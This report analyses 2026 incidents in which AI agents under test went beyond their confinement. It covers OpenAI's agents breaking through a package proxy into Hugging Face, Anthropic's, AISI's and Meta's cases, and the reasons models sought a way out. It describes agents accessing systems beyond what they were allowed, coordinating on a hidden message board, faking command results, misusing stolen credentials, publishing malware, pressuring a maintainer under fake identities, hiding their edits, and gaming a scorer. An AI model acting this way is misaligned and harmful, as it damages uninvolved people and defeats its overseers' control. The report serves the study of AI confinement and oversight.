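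Because the model was following instructions, its success shows that it had the ability, but not that it would choose to use it. Ability and willingness can change in opposite directions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its November model was better at discovering flaws but less inclined to escape in controlled tests.

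### What a planted flaw can show

In most of these tests, the researchers made sure that there was a flaw to use. A real system may not have one. The chance that an AI gets through a barrier is:

chance that a usable flaw exists × chance that the AI finds and uses it if it exists

A benchmark with a planted flaw measures only how often an AI finds and uses a flaw that is present. An operator also needs to know how likely their sandbox is to have one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model escapes from 80% of sandboxes that contain a usable flaw. If half of neglected sandboxes and 5% of well-kept ones contain such a flaw, the model would escape from 40% of the neglected sandboxes and 4% of the well-kept ones. The same benchmark score can therefore imply very different risks for two operators.

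The 80% would probably be too high for a well-kept sandbox. Most flaws left in it would be undocumented, so the model could not have read about them during training. SandboxEscapeBench also gave the model the task of getting out, which is a reason to keep looking. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early on ExploitGym because they concluded that the flaw was unusable.

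Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. ExploitGym's main scores come from one time-limited attempt per task, while an operator may run many agents for days. Different models also succeeded on different tasks. Counting longer runs, the models solved 239 different tasks between them, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours.

While Marchand and colleagues were developing SandboxEscapeBench, models also found four ways out that the researchers had not planted. In two cases, the models used default login details that nobody had changed on the virtual machine, the layer meant to keep the test safe. The researchers closed these openings, but the episode is useful evidence about real systems because sandbox specialists had made an ordinary mistake.

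ExploitGym's "any flaw" column also suggests that models can find flaws themselves. Mythos Preview retrieved the code 69 times and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times using a flaw other than the one they were told to use. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw near the intended one. Occasionally it stopped working on the intended flaw and searched the program for others. However, the programs were old versions, and the models may already have had information about some of their flaws, which weakens this as evidence of discovery.

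### Finding new flaws

Stronger evidence comes from flaws that a model could not have learned about in training. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. People had exploited all 12 in real life, but only after the models' training data ended. The models had to find each flaw themselves and exploit it in a simulation. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with up to eight attempts at each.

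Anthropic also let Mythos Preview search real software for flaws, with the makers' permission where the code was not public. The company reported that the model found zero-days with very little human guidance and turned many of them into working attacks. This shows that models can find new flaws, but not that a model can find one in a particular system. A search across many programs succeeds if it finds a flaw in any of them, but a confined AI needs one in the few systems it can reach.

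Finding a flaw and using it also remain separate skills in newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model had become better at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a model could help defenders find bugs to repair, but be worse at carrying out attacks than one might expect from the bugs it finds.

The test closest to a well-maintained system gave a more reassuring result. Outside testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview in a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. According to the April system card, the model was very good at escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations, but it found no new way out of this sandbox. Anthropic cautioned that such results are a lower bound on what the model can do, since it was still improving when it reached its token limit. Later models may also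 do better. Even a secure sandbox protects only one boundary. The zero-day that OpenAI's agents used in July was in the package proxy outside the sandbox.

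## What happened when OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several of its own models on ExploitGym, the benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access. Within a week, some of them had reached the internet through the package proxy and broken into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. This is the closest real example so far of the argument that a short list of permitted actions does not limit an AI's effects, because the agents got out through a service they were allowed to use.

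### What the agents were allowed to do

Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could contact Artifactory, the internal package proxy, to install software. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called this a "highly isolated environment" with network access only for installing packages.

The agents needed packages for some of their work, and Artifactory could supply those packages only because it had its own internet access. OpenAI also gave the agents a login for Artifactory, which many separate runs shared.

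OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, unable to contact the others. It had switched off the misuse filters that its public products use, so that the test would measure the models' full hacking ability.

Two models took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

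### The first way out, in May

The trouble started two months earlier, during training, with a task unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had mistakenly set an impossible task, since the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but it happened to leave a file there.

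On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents soon found notes like this one and added their own, and Artifactory became what OpenAI calls a message board. The login OpenAI had given the agents allowed them to write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this.

By 26 May, agents were using a flaw that made Artifactory send web requests for them, an indirect path that the setup had always made possible. Some of the information they needed to do this had come from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that some agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what this meant for confinement.

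Some agents reached Hugging Face in May without using any flaw. Their tasks allowed them to browse through OpenAI's web cache. On 13 May, one of them found a Hugging Face user's access token already exposed online and used it to look for a missing file. On 26 May, others found six exposed tokens and used them to create material on the site. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but it was an early sign of how useful other people's exposed credentials would be.

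### An alarm, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that let them turn their ordinary login into an administrator's. They could then run their own commands on the service.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert may have seemed less serious than it was because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking.

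The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it, and on 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over the next day OpenAI blocked the flaw, limited the kinds of requests agents could send, removed the shared login from new runs and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. It then switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

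These repairs were sensible, but the agents could still contact a complex service that could contact the internet, so one more flaw would be enough to let them out.

OpenAI also restarted without combining what its own staff had seen. One team had noticed the message board and the internet access in May, and on-call staff had identified the board in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The switch to a fresh copy wiped the board, but only as a side effect.

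It could not undo the research model's training. OpenAI says the model had been learning during the weeks when both the message board and internet access were available. On the first day after the restart in July, agents running that model found a new way to leave each other messages.

### From the package proxy to Hugging Face

By 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One was the agent that ran into OpenAI's outbound controls and then bypassed them through Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet a day earlier, so breaking out of the sandbox was evidently not necessary for internet access.

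The agents were looking for anything that might help them get a passing score on ExploitGym. On 9 July, one of them found an application that ran a related hacking test. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put it online without requiring a login. The agent took control of the application, which gave the group a base outside OpenAI with much freer access to the internet. Hugging Face clarified that Modal's own platform was not breached (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

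Agents also guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They first tried fairly ordinary ways in, such as opening accounts and requesting access to private datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that a few requests succeeded and others got no reply. Hugging Face sometimes rejected the agents as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server.

The agents used exposed credentials to get past this obstacle. On 10 July, one agent found 14 credentials that belonged to real users and allowed anyone who had them to upload material. The agent posted them on the message board so that every other agent there could use them too.

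On 11 July an agent used this access to upload a dataset that exploited an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's processing system. This exposed some of the system's files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal services. Later that day, agents used another unknown flaw to run commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

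The agents got into systems belonging to several different owners, and not always through a flaw in the software:

| Whose system | What the agents reached | What let them in |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one machine; four private code repositories | Users' exposed credentials, then unknown flaws |
| A customer of Modal | One application | No login, and a flaw in the application |
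| Users of other online services | Individual accounts | Exposed credentials |
| OpenAI | Administrator access to a research cluster | Flaws in Artifactory and a published flaw in Linux |

The break-in to OpenAI's research cluster, which ended on 19 July, was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and played no part in it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The Linux flaw they used was already public, so they only had to find an unpatched machine.

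The intrusion at Hugging Face spread at least as much through credentials as through software flaws. The agents used users' credentials to upload the first dataset. The servers they broke into held more credentials, for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code and staff messaging system. Each of these gave the agents further access without their having to find a new flaw.

The agents did less damage than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets, and said that the company's published software was clean. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also proposed a change to some of the company's private code, but it never went into use.

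Forlini reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and that most of them failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, said that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Even so, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the intrusion in September as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had identified from its models.

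### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, which took place mainly over a weekend, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company shut out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July. By then the attack had slowed, because many of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget.

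To work out what had happened, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but their misuse filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, the downloadable model, and ran it on its own computers. The attacking agents had been running without such filters, so for a while the filters hindered only the defenders.

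When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials inside its own network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them, and had found the internet address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21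 July.

That was 56 days after agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory, and eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August technical report adds that the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared notes. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the link if the agents had avoided its internal systems after 13 July.

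### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to investigate how the agents behaved, and their findings are the main outside evidence on the scale of the incident. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them, a small minority, made contact on the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

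These counts are fairly reliable. The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work, which were complete apart from small gaps in most of them. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them, and the results suggested that the records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The investigators were less sure about details within the records. They had six days on site, too little time to read so much material, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if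 it had.

About 7% of the records were also slightly false, because an agent had faked the result of one of its own commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a well-made fake would be harder to find.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed the seven questions it would cover. Almost all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the first escape in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's research cluster. They also could not run the research model. Their remit excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The figures of 41 servers and four code repositories therefore come from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike help check its main findings.

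The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This is useful reassurance about what they wrote, but it does not make up for the questions they could not ask. Any later investigation on the same terms would again depend on the company being willing to invite one.

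California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

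### How the case fits the argument

The argument's first premise is that the receiving system determines what an AI's output does. OpenAI expected Artifactory to answer requests by supplying packages. Because of its flaws, it also passed the agents' traffic to the internet and, at times, gave them administrator powers. It stored their messages too, which didn't depend on a flaw. Nobody had considered that letting agents install software would have this effect.

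The second premise, that complex systems contain unknown flaws, held repeatedly. The agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between late June and mid-July, and others at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have solved the problem by installing an update for a single bug.

The case adds the most evidence for the third premise, that a capable AI can find such flaws. Unlike in most of the benchmarks, nobody had planted a flaw, and the agents could reach very few systems. They still found previously unknown flaws in one of those systems, and after OpenAI closed the first route, they found another route within about a day.

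The agents also got out using access they already had, as the fourth premise requires. They had permission to contact Artifactory, which let them send it requests that its makers and operator had not planned for. Just before the July escape, OpenAI had even narrowed the kinds of request Artifactory would accept. But the premise applies only to getting out. By the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, they could use the whole internet and other people's credentials, and were no longer limited to a short list of actions.

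The last premise is that the AI has some reason to do all this. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that could not be solved as intended.

There is a strong case for blaming OpenAI's security more than the arrangement itself for how far the damage spread. The agents shared a login, a machine lacked a published patch, and staff let the run continue after an alert had correctly identified what was happening. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and removed the proxy until it understood the problem, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. OpenAI's security is a weaker explanation of how the agents got out, because an operator can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, and the first escape had already happened in May.

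Three unusual features of the case each limit how far it applies to other AI systems. The first is that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But developers will keep running some tests without those safeguards, and the instructions change only how the model behaves, without fixing the flaws in the proxy.

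The task also called for hacking, so the agents were already thinking about how to exploit software. The agents were instructed in ExploitGym to use one particular flaw in one particular program, so attacking Artifactory was outside the task, but it was a smaller departure from the task than it would have been for an agent writing a letter. A hacking test isn't strictly necessary for an agent to attempt this, since the agent doing the spreadsheet task of 8 May also tried to get out through Artifactory, although it failed.

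A very large number of agents were working at once and sharing what they found. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Sharing also makes repeated attempts more effective, because all the agents can immediately use what worked for one. An operator who runs one agent at a time therefore faces a smaller risk. The size of the difference is hard to judge, because a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first flaw at Hugging Face, and hundreds of others joined only after it had shown that the flaw worked.

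## What do the cases show in which the way out was already open?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in the package proxy before they could reach the internet. In several other incidents in 2026, agents attacked real organisations without getting past any working barrier, because somebody had connected the test to the internet by mistake or on purpose. These incidents are weaker evidence that an AI can break out of confinement, but they better show how little it may need to get into outside systems once it is online.

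### Four tests that should have been offline

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. In September the company added a fourth case, from January.

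In all four cases the model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which it has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected, and neither company knew. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag, and the usual misuse filters were off.

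The route to the internet varied. Claude Opus 4.7 worked in a container with direct internet access. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got out indirectly, through machines in the exercise that had their own internet access. Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that turned out to work on the real internet. Checking only whether the model's own container could open a web page would have caught the Opus 4.7 problem but might well have missed the others.

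### What each model did

Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company with almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, it failed to get the flag from the fictional target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. Across these runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's September account, in the most aggressive run the model downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the website was real but treated it as part of the exercise.

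Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software, because it expected the fictional company to install it. It spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated.

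PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials while doing this, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

The scanner is the closest match in these four cases to the argument's first premise, that the receiving system determines what an output does. Mythos 5 had not aimed the package at the security company and did not know the company existed. The other 14 systems ran the same package and, as far as Anthropic reports, gave the model no further access. The difference was in how the company had set up its scanner, which was also a kind of sandbox. It failed because it held credentials that the code inside could reach.

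The internal research model lost its target halfway through, when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model then searched elsewhere for the flag, scanning roughly 9,000 targets and getting into one company's application. It used credentials from an exposed page and a well-known type of database flaw, then downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging in July, but its later experiments suggested that the model would usually have continued longer.

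The Opus 4.6 version accidentally broke its own target and tried to give up. The command for ending the task failed because of a separate misconfiguration, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then found a third party's machine that it could access, and a password stored there gave it administrator control. It collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information before its budget ran out.

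None of these models needed a new flaw to get online. Anthropic said that in the three cases it disclosed in July, Claude used basic techniques against outside systems, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, and did not use any complex vulnerability.

### How the search grew

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It started looking on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three cases by the next day. But an AI agent did the searching, and it missed a set of records that included the January case. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

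Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

That is fairly good evidence that serious cases at Anthropic were rare, though "similar or greater severity" leaves room for milder ones. Claude can also misjudge this kind of record. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, built on another Claude model, and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. The wider search did, however, find all four known cases again.

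Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, contained an attack on a real organisation. Many of those runs may never have had a working connection, so this rate is not the chance that a connected agent will attack somebody.

Nobody outside had reported a problem. PyPI had removed one package, as it does with other malware, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected anything. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

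Nearly all of these facts come from Anthropic. The company signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and to employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Its publications since September cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report from August. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), which METR's president gave at a hearing on 30 September, discussed incidents across the industry. METR also runs its own evaluations, and it said in August that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

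### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

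Because every run had internet access, these numbers come closer to a real rate than Anthropic's do. Mythos 5 must account for nine of the 10 runs that went out of bounds, out of the 43 it made, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in 44 runs between them. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so one in five may overstate how often Mythos 5 would go out of bounds without help.

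In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to press one of them for approval. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

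Agents also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

This was persuasion, as in Yudkowsky's role-plays, but the agent was already online. The person it tried to persuade was a stranger who didn't know a test was going on, whereas the gatekeepers in the role-plays knew what they were guarding.

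The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation itself might have caught the agents days earlier, but AISI had none. AISI said it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

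### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed its own case in early August. A misconfiguration during testing by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, according to a Meta statement quoted in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report.

Irregular had also built the environments in Anthropic's four cases, so the Meta case is weaker evidence than it seems of how often testers make this kind of mistake. It does illustrate the problem of sharing a supplier, since two competing developers used Irregular and both had models reach the internet when they should not have.

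Google has confirmed that one of its models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported the case in September 2026, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

### The cases side by side

The table compares OpenAI's case with Anthropic's four, AISI's and Meta's.

| Case | Outbound access | New flaw needed to get online? | What the agents used on outside systems | Who noticed, and when |
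|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack (July) | Blocked, except through the package proxy | Yes | Exposed credentials, then new flaws | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 version (January) | Left open by mistake | No | Accessible machine, stored password | Anthropic, in August |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Left open by mistake | No | Basic weaknesses in a company's website | Anthropic, on 24 July |
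| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Left open by mistake | No | Malicious package, then leaked credentials | PyPI removed the package within an hour; Anthropic found the run on 24 July |
| Anthropic, research model | Left open by mistake | No | Credentials on an exposed page, a common database flaw | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| AISI (25–28 July) | Granted | No | Fake identities and malicious code, unsuccessfully | A maintainer refused the code; AISI saw unusual traffic on 28 July |
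| Meta | Left open by mistake | No | A vulnerability in a third party's service | Meta disclosed it in early August |

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sorts the incidents in much the same way in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He complains that people have lumped together different failures, and thinks their common feature was a lack of monitoring. This fits Anthropic's cases well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI staff traced an alert to the agents in June and still let the run continue.

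### Were these escapes?

News outlets disagreed about whether to call Anthropic's cases escapes. ABC News used the word "escaped" in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the environment had been connected through a misunderstanding and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. AISI said more firmly that its own incident was not a case of a model escaping its sandbox.

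The operational reading is right about the cause. No protection designed to keep these models off the internet was working, so they did not defeat one. If Irregular's environments had been sealed, the same models with the same prompts would have had no real company to attack, and Anthropic still thinks so after its longer investigation. Counting these cases as breakouts comparable to OpenAI's would overstate how well current models can get out of a closed network. The cases are also poor tests of the argument's most demanding premise, that an AI can reach further through the few actions it has, because an agent with open internet access can take many actions.

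But an operational failure can also be an escape. In the broad sense, an AI escapes when it gains access that its confinement should have prevented, even if it exploits no security flaw. Anthropic meant its models to have no internet access, but they got it. By that standard, its four cases and Meta's are escapes, and easy ones. AISI's case barely qualifies, if at all, because AISI had allowed the access and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The agents went beyond the scope of the test but stayed within any limits AISI had set on where they could go.

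The label also mixes up the state of the network with the behaviour of the model. A bad setting let the models out, but a better-behaved model would have done less once it was out. Anthropic has changed its view only of the behaviour. In July it called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. In September it wrote that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

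Scientific American quotes two researchers who emphasise different causes. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers took routes that nobody had authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's account of how these tests went wrong is more persuasive, but Hobbhahn's point matters more for future tests that are set up badly, and the record of 2026 suggests there will be some.

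The distinction between a wrong setting and a software flaw may not matter much to an operator in practice, because both leave an opening. Two experienced companies wrongly believed for months that these environments were offline, and none of the models involved had to be especially capable to benefit.

### Why weak passwords still matter

Weak passwords and exposed pages lower the ability an AI needs at every step after it gets online, because finding one takes little skill. They therefore matter to an argument about unknown flaws in complex systems, even though they are old problems with well-known remedies.

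OpenAI's agents needed a previously unknown flaw to get out, and such flaws are hard to find, but exposed credentials made much of what followed easier. In Anthropic's cases, a mistake had already left a way out. An early version of Opus 4.6 could manage the remaining steps, although even the released version did poorly on ExploitGym.

Having many targets also helps the attacker. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one. Suppose, with an invented figure, that only one system in 10,000 has a weakness this basic, and that the systems are independent. A scan of 9,000 systems would then have a 59% chance of including at least one with the weakness. A confined agent that can contact only three well-maintained services has very poor odds by comparison, so even brief or partial access to the wider internet greatly improves its chances.

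Outside organisations should use better passwords and take down exposed pages, which would help. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was following ordinary good practice, and PyPI's automatic checks limited the damage from Mythos 5's package. But an operator cannot count other organisations' security as one of its own protections. AISI had no arrangement with that maintainer, and Anthropic had no say in how a security company configured its scanner.

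## Why did the models look for a way out?

An open network and a weak password make an attack possible, but an AI still has to attempt one. The last premise of the argument about short lists of permitted actions is that a confined AI has some reason to try to do more than its list allows.

In its classic form, this premise applies whatever the AI is trying to do. Information, computing power and freedom to act help with almost any goal, from curing a disease to winning at chess. A capable AI would work this out and seek them, even if nobody had trained it to. Writers on AI risk call the idea instrumental convergence, because AIs with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Many of them extend it to survival, since an AI can't pursue any goal once somebody switches it off.

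But an AI that can finish its task inside the sandbox gains little by leaving, and trying to leave takes effort it could spend on the task. If the classic argument is right, an AI should be most inclined to leave when it can't do its task with what it has. Investigators found roughly this in 2026, although there were also other causes.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

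Many of these tasks may have had no proper solution. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody can use the specified flaw to break into the target. ExploitGym's creators included such tasks unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance which flaws an attacker can use. They estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible. The agent that started the main message board in July was given an impossible task. The program discarded whatever the bug the agent was assigned produced, so the bug could never reveal the secret code.

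OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's public products permit. This may be partly because an agent that works for days has more chances to come across the board. Agents with hard tasks tend to work longest, so the figures don't separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of having time to look around.

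Anthropic's internal research model had started searching the internet after its target machine shut down. In an experiment, Anthropic reran the model from that point with an added instruction that if the environment was broken, it could end the task with a command and would not be penalised. The model gave up every time within four turns. An AI that valued access for its own sake would have had little reason to take the offer. When Anthropic restarted the model from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

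The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its tasks. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

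Milder rule-breaking is common in such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action a model took to achieve its goal, a much wider category than leaving a sandbox.

### A check that did not exist

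OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret codes, which gave them the answer to every task. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to reject any code that they had not obtained through the intended flaw, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to make it accept their codes.

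Much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn about that check, but OpenAI had not included it in its version of the test. The agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the codes they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials more generally. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The exact split is uncertain because the investigators had little time to check the labels and the two leading motives often overlapped.

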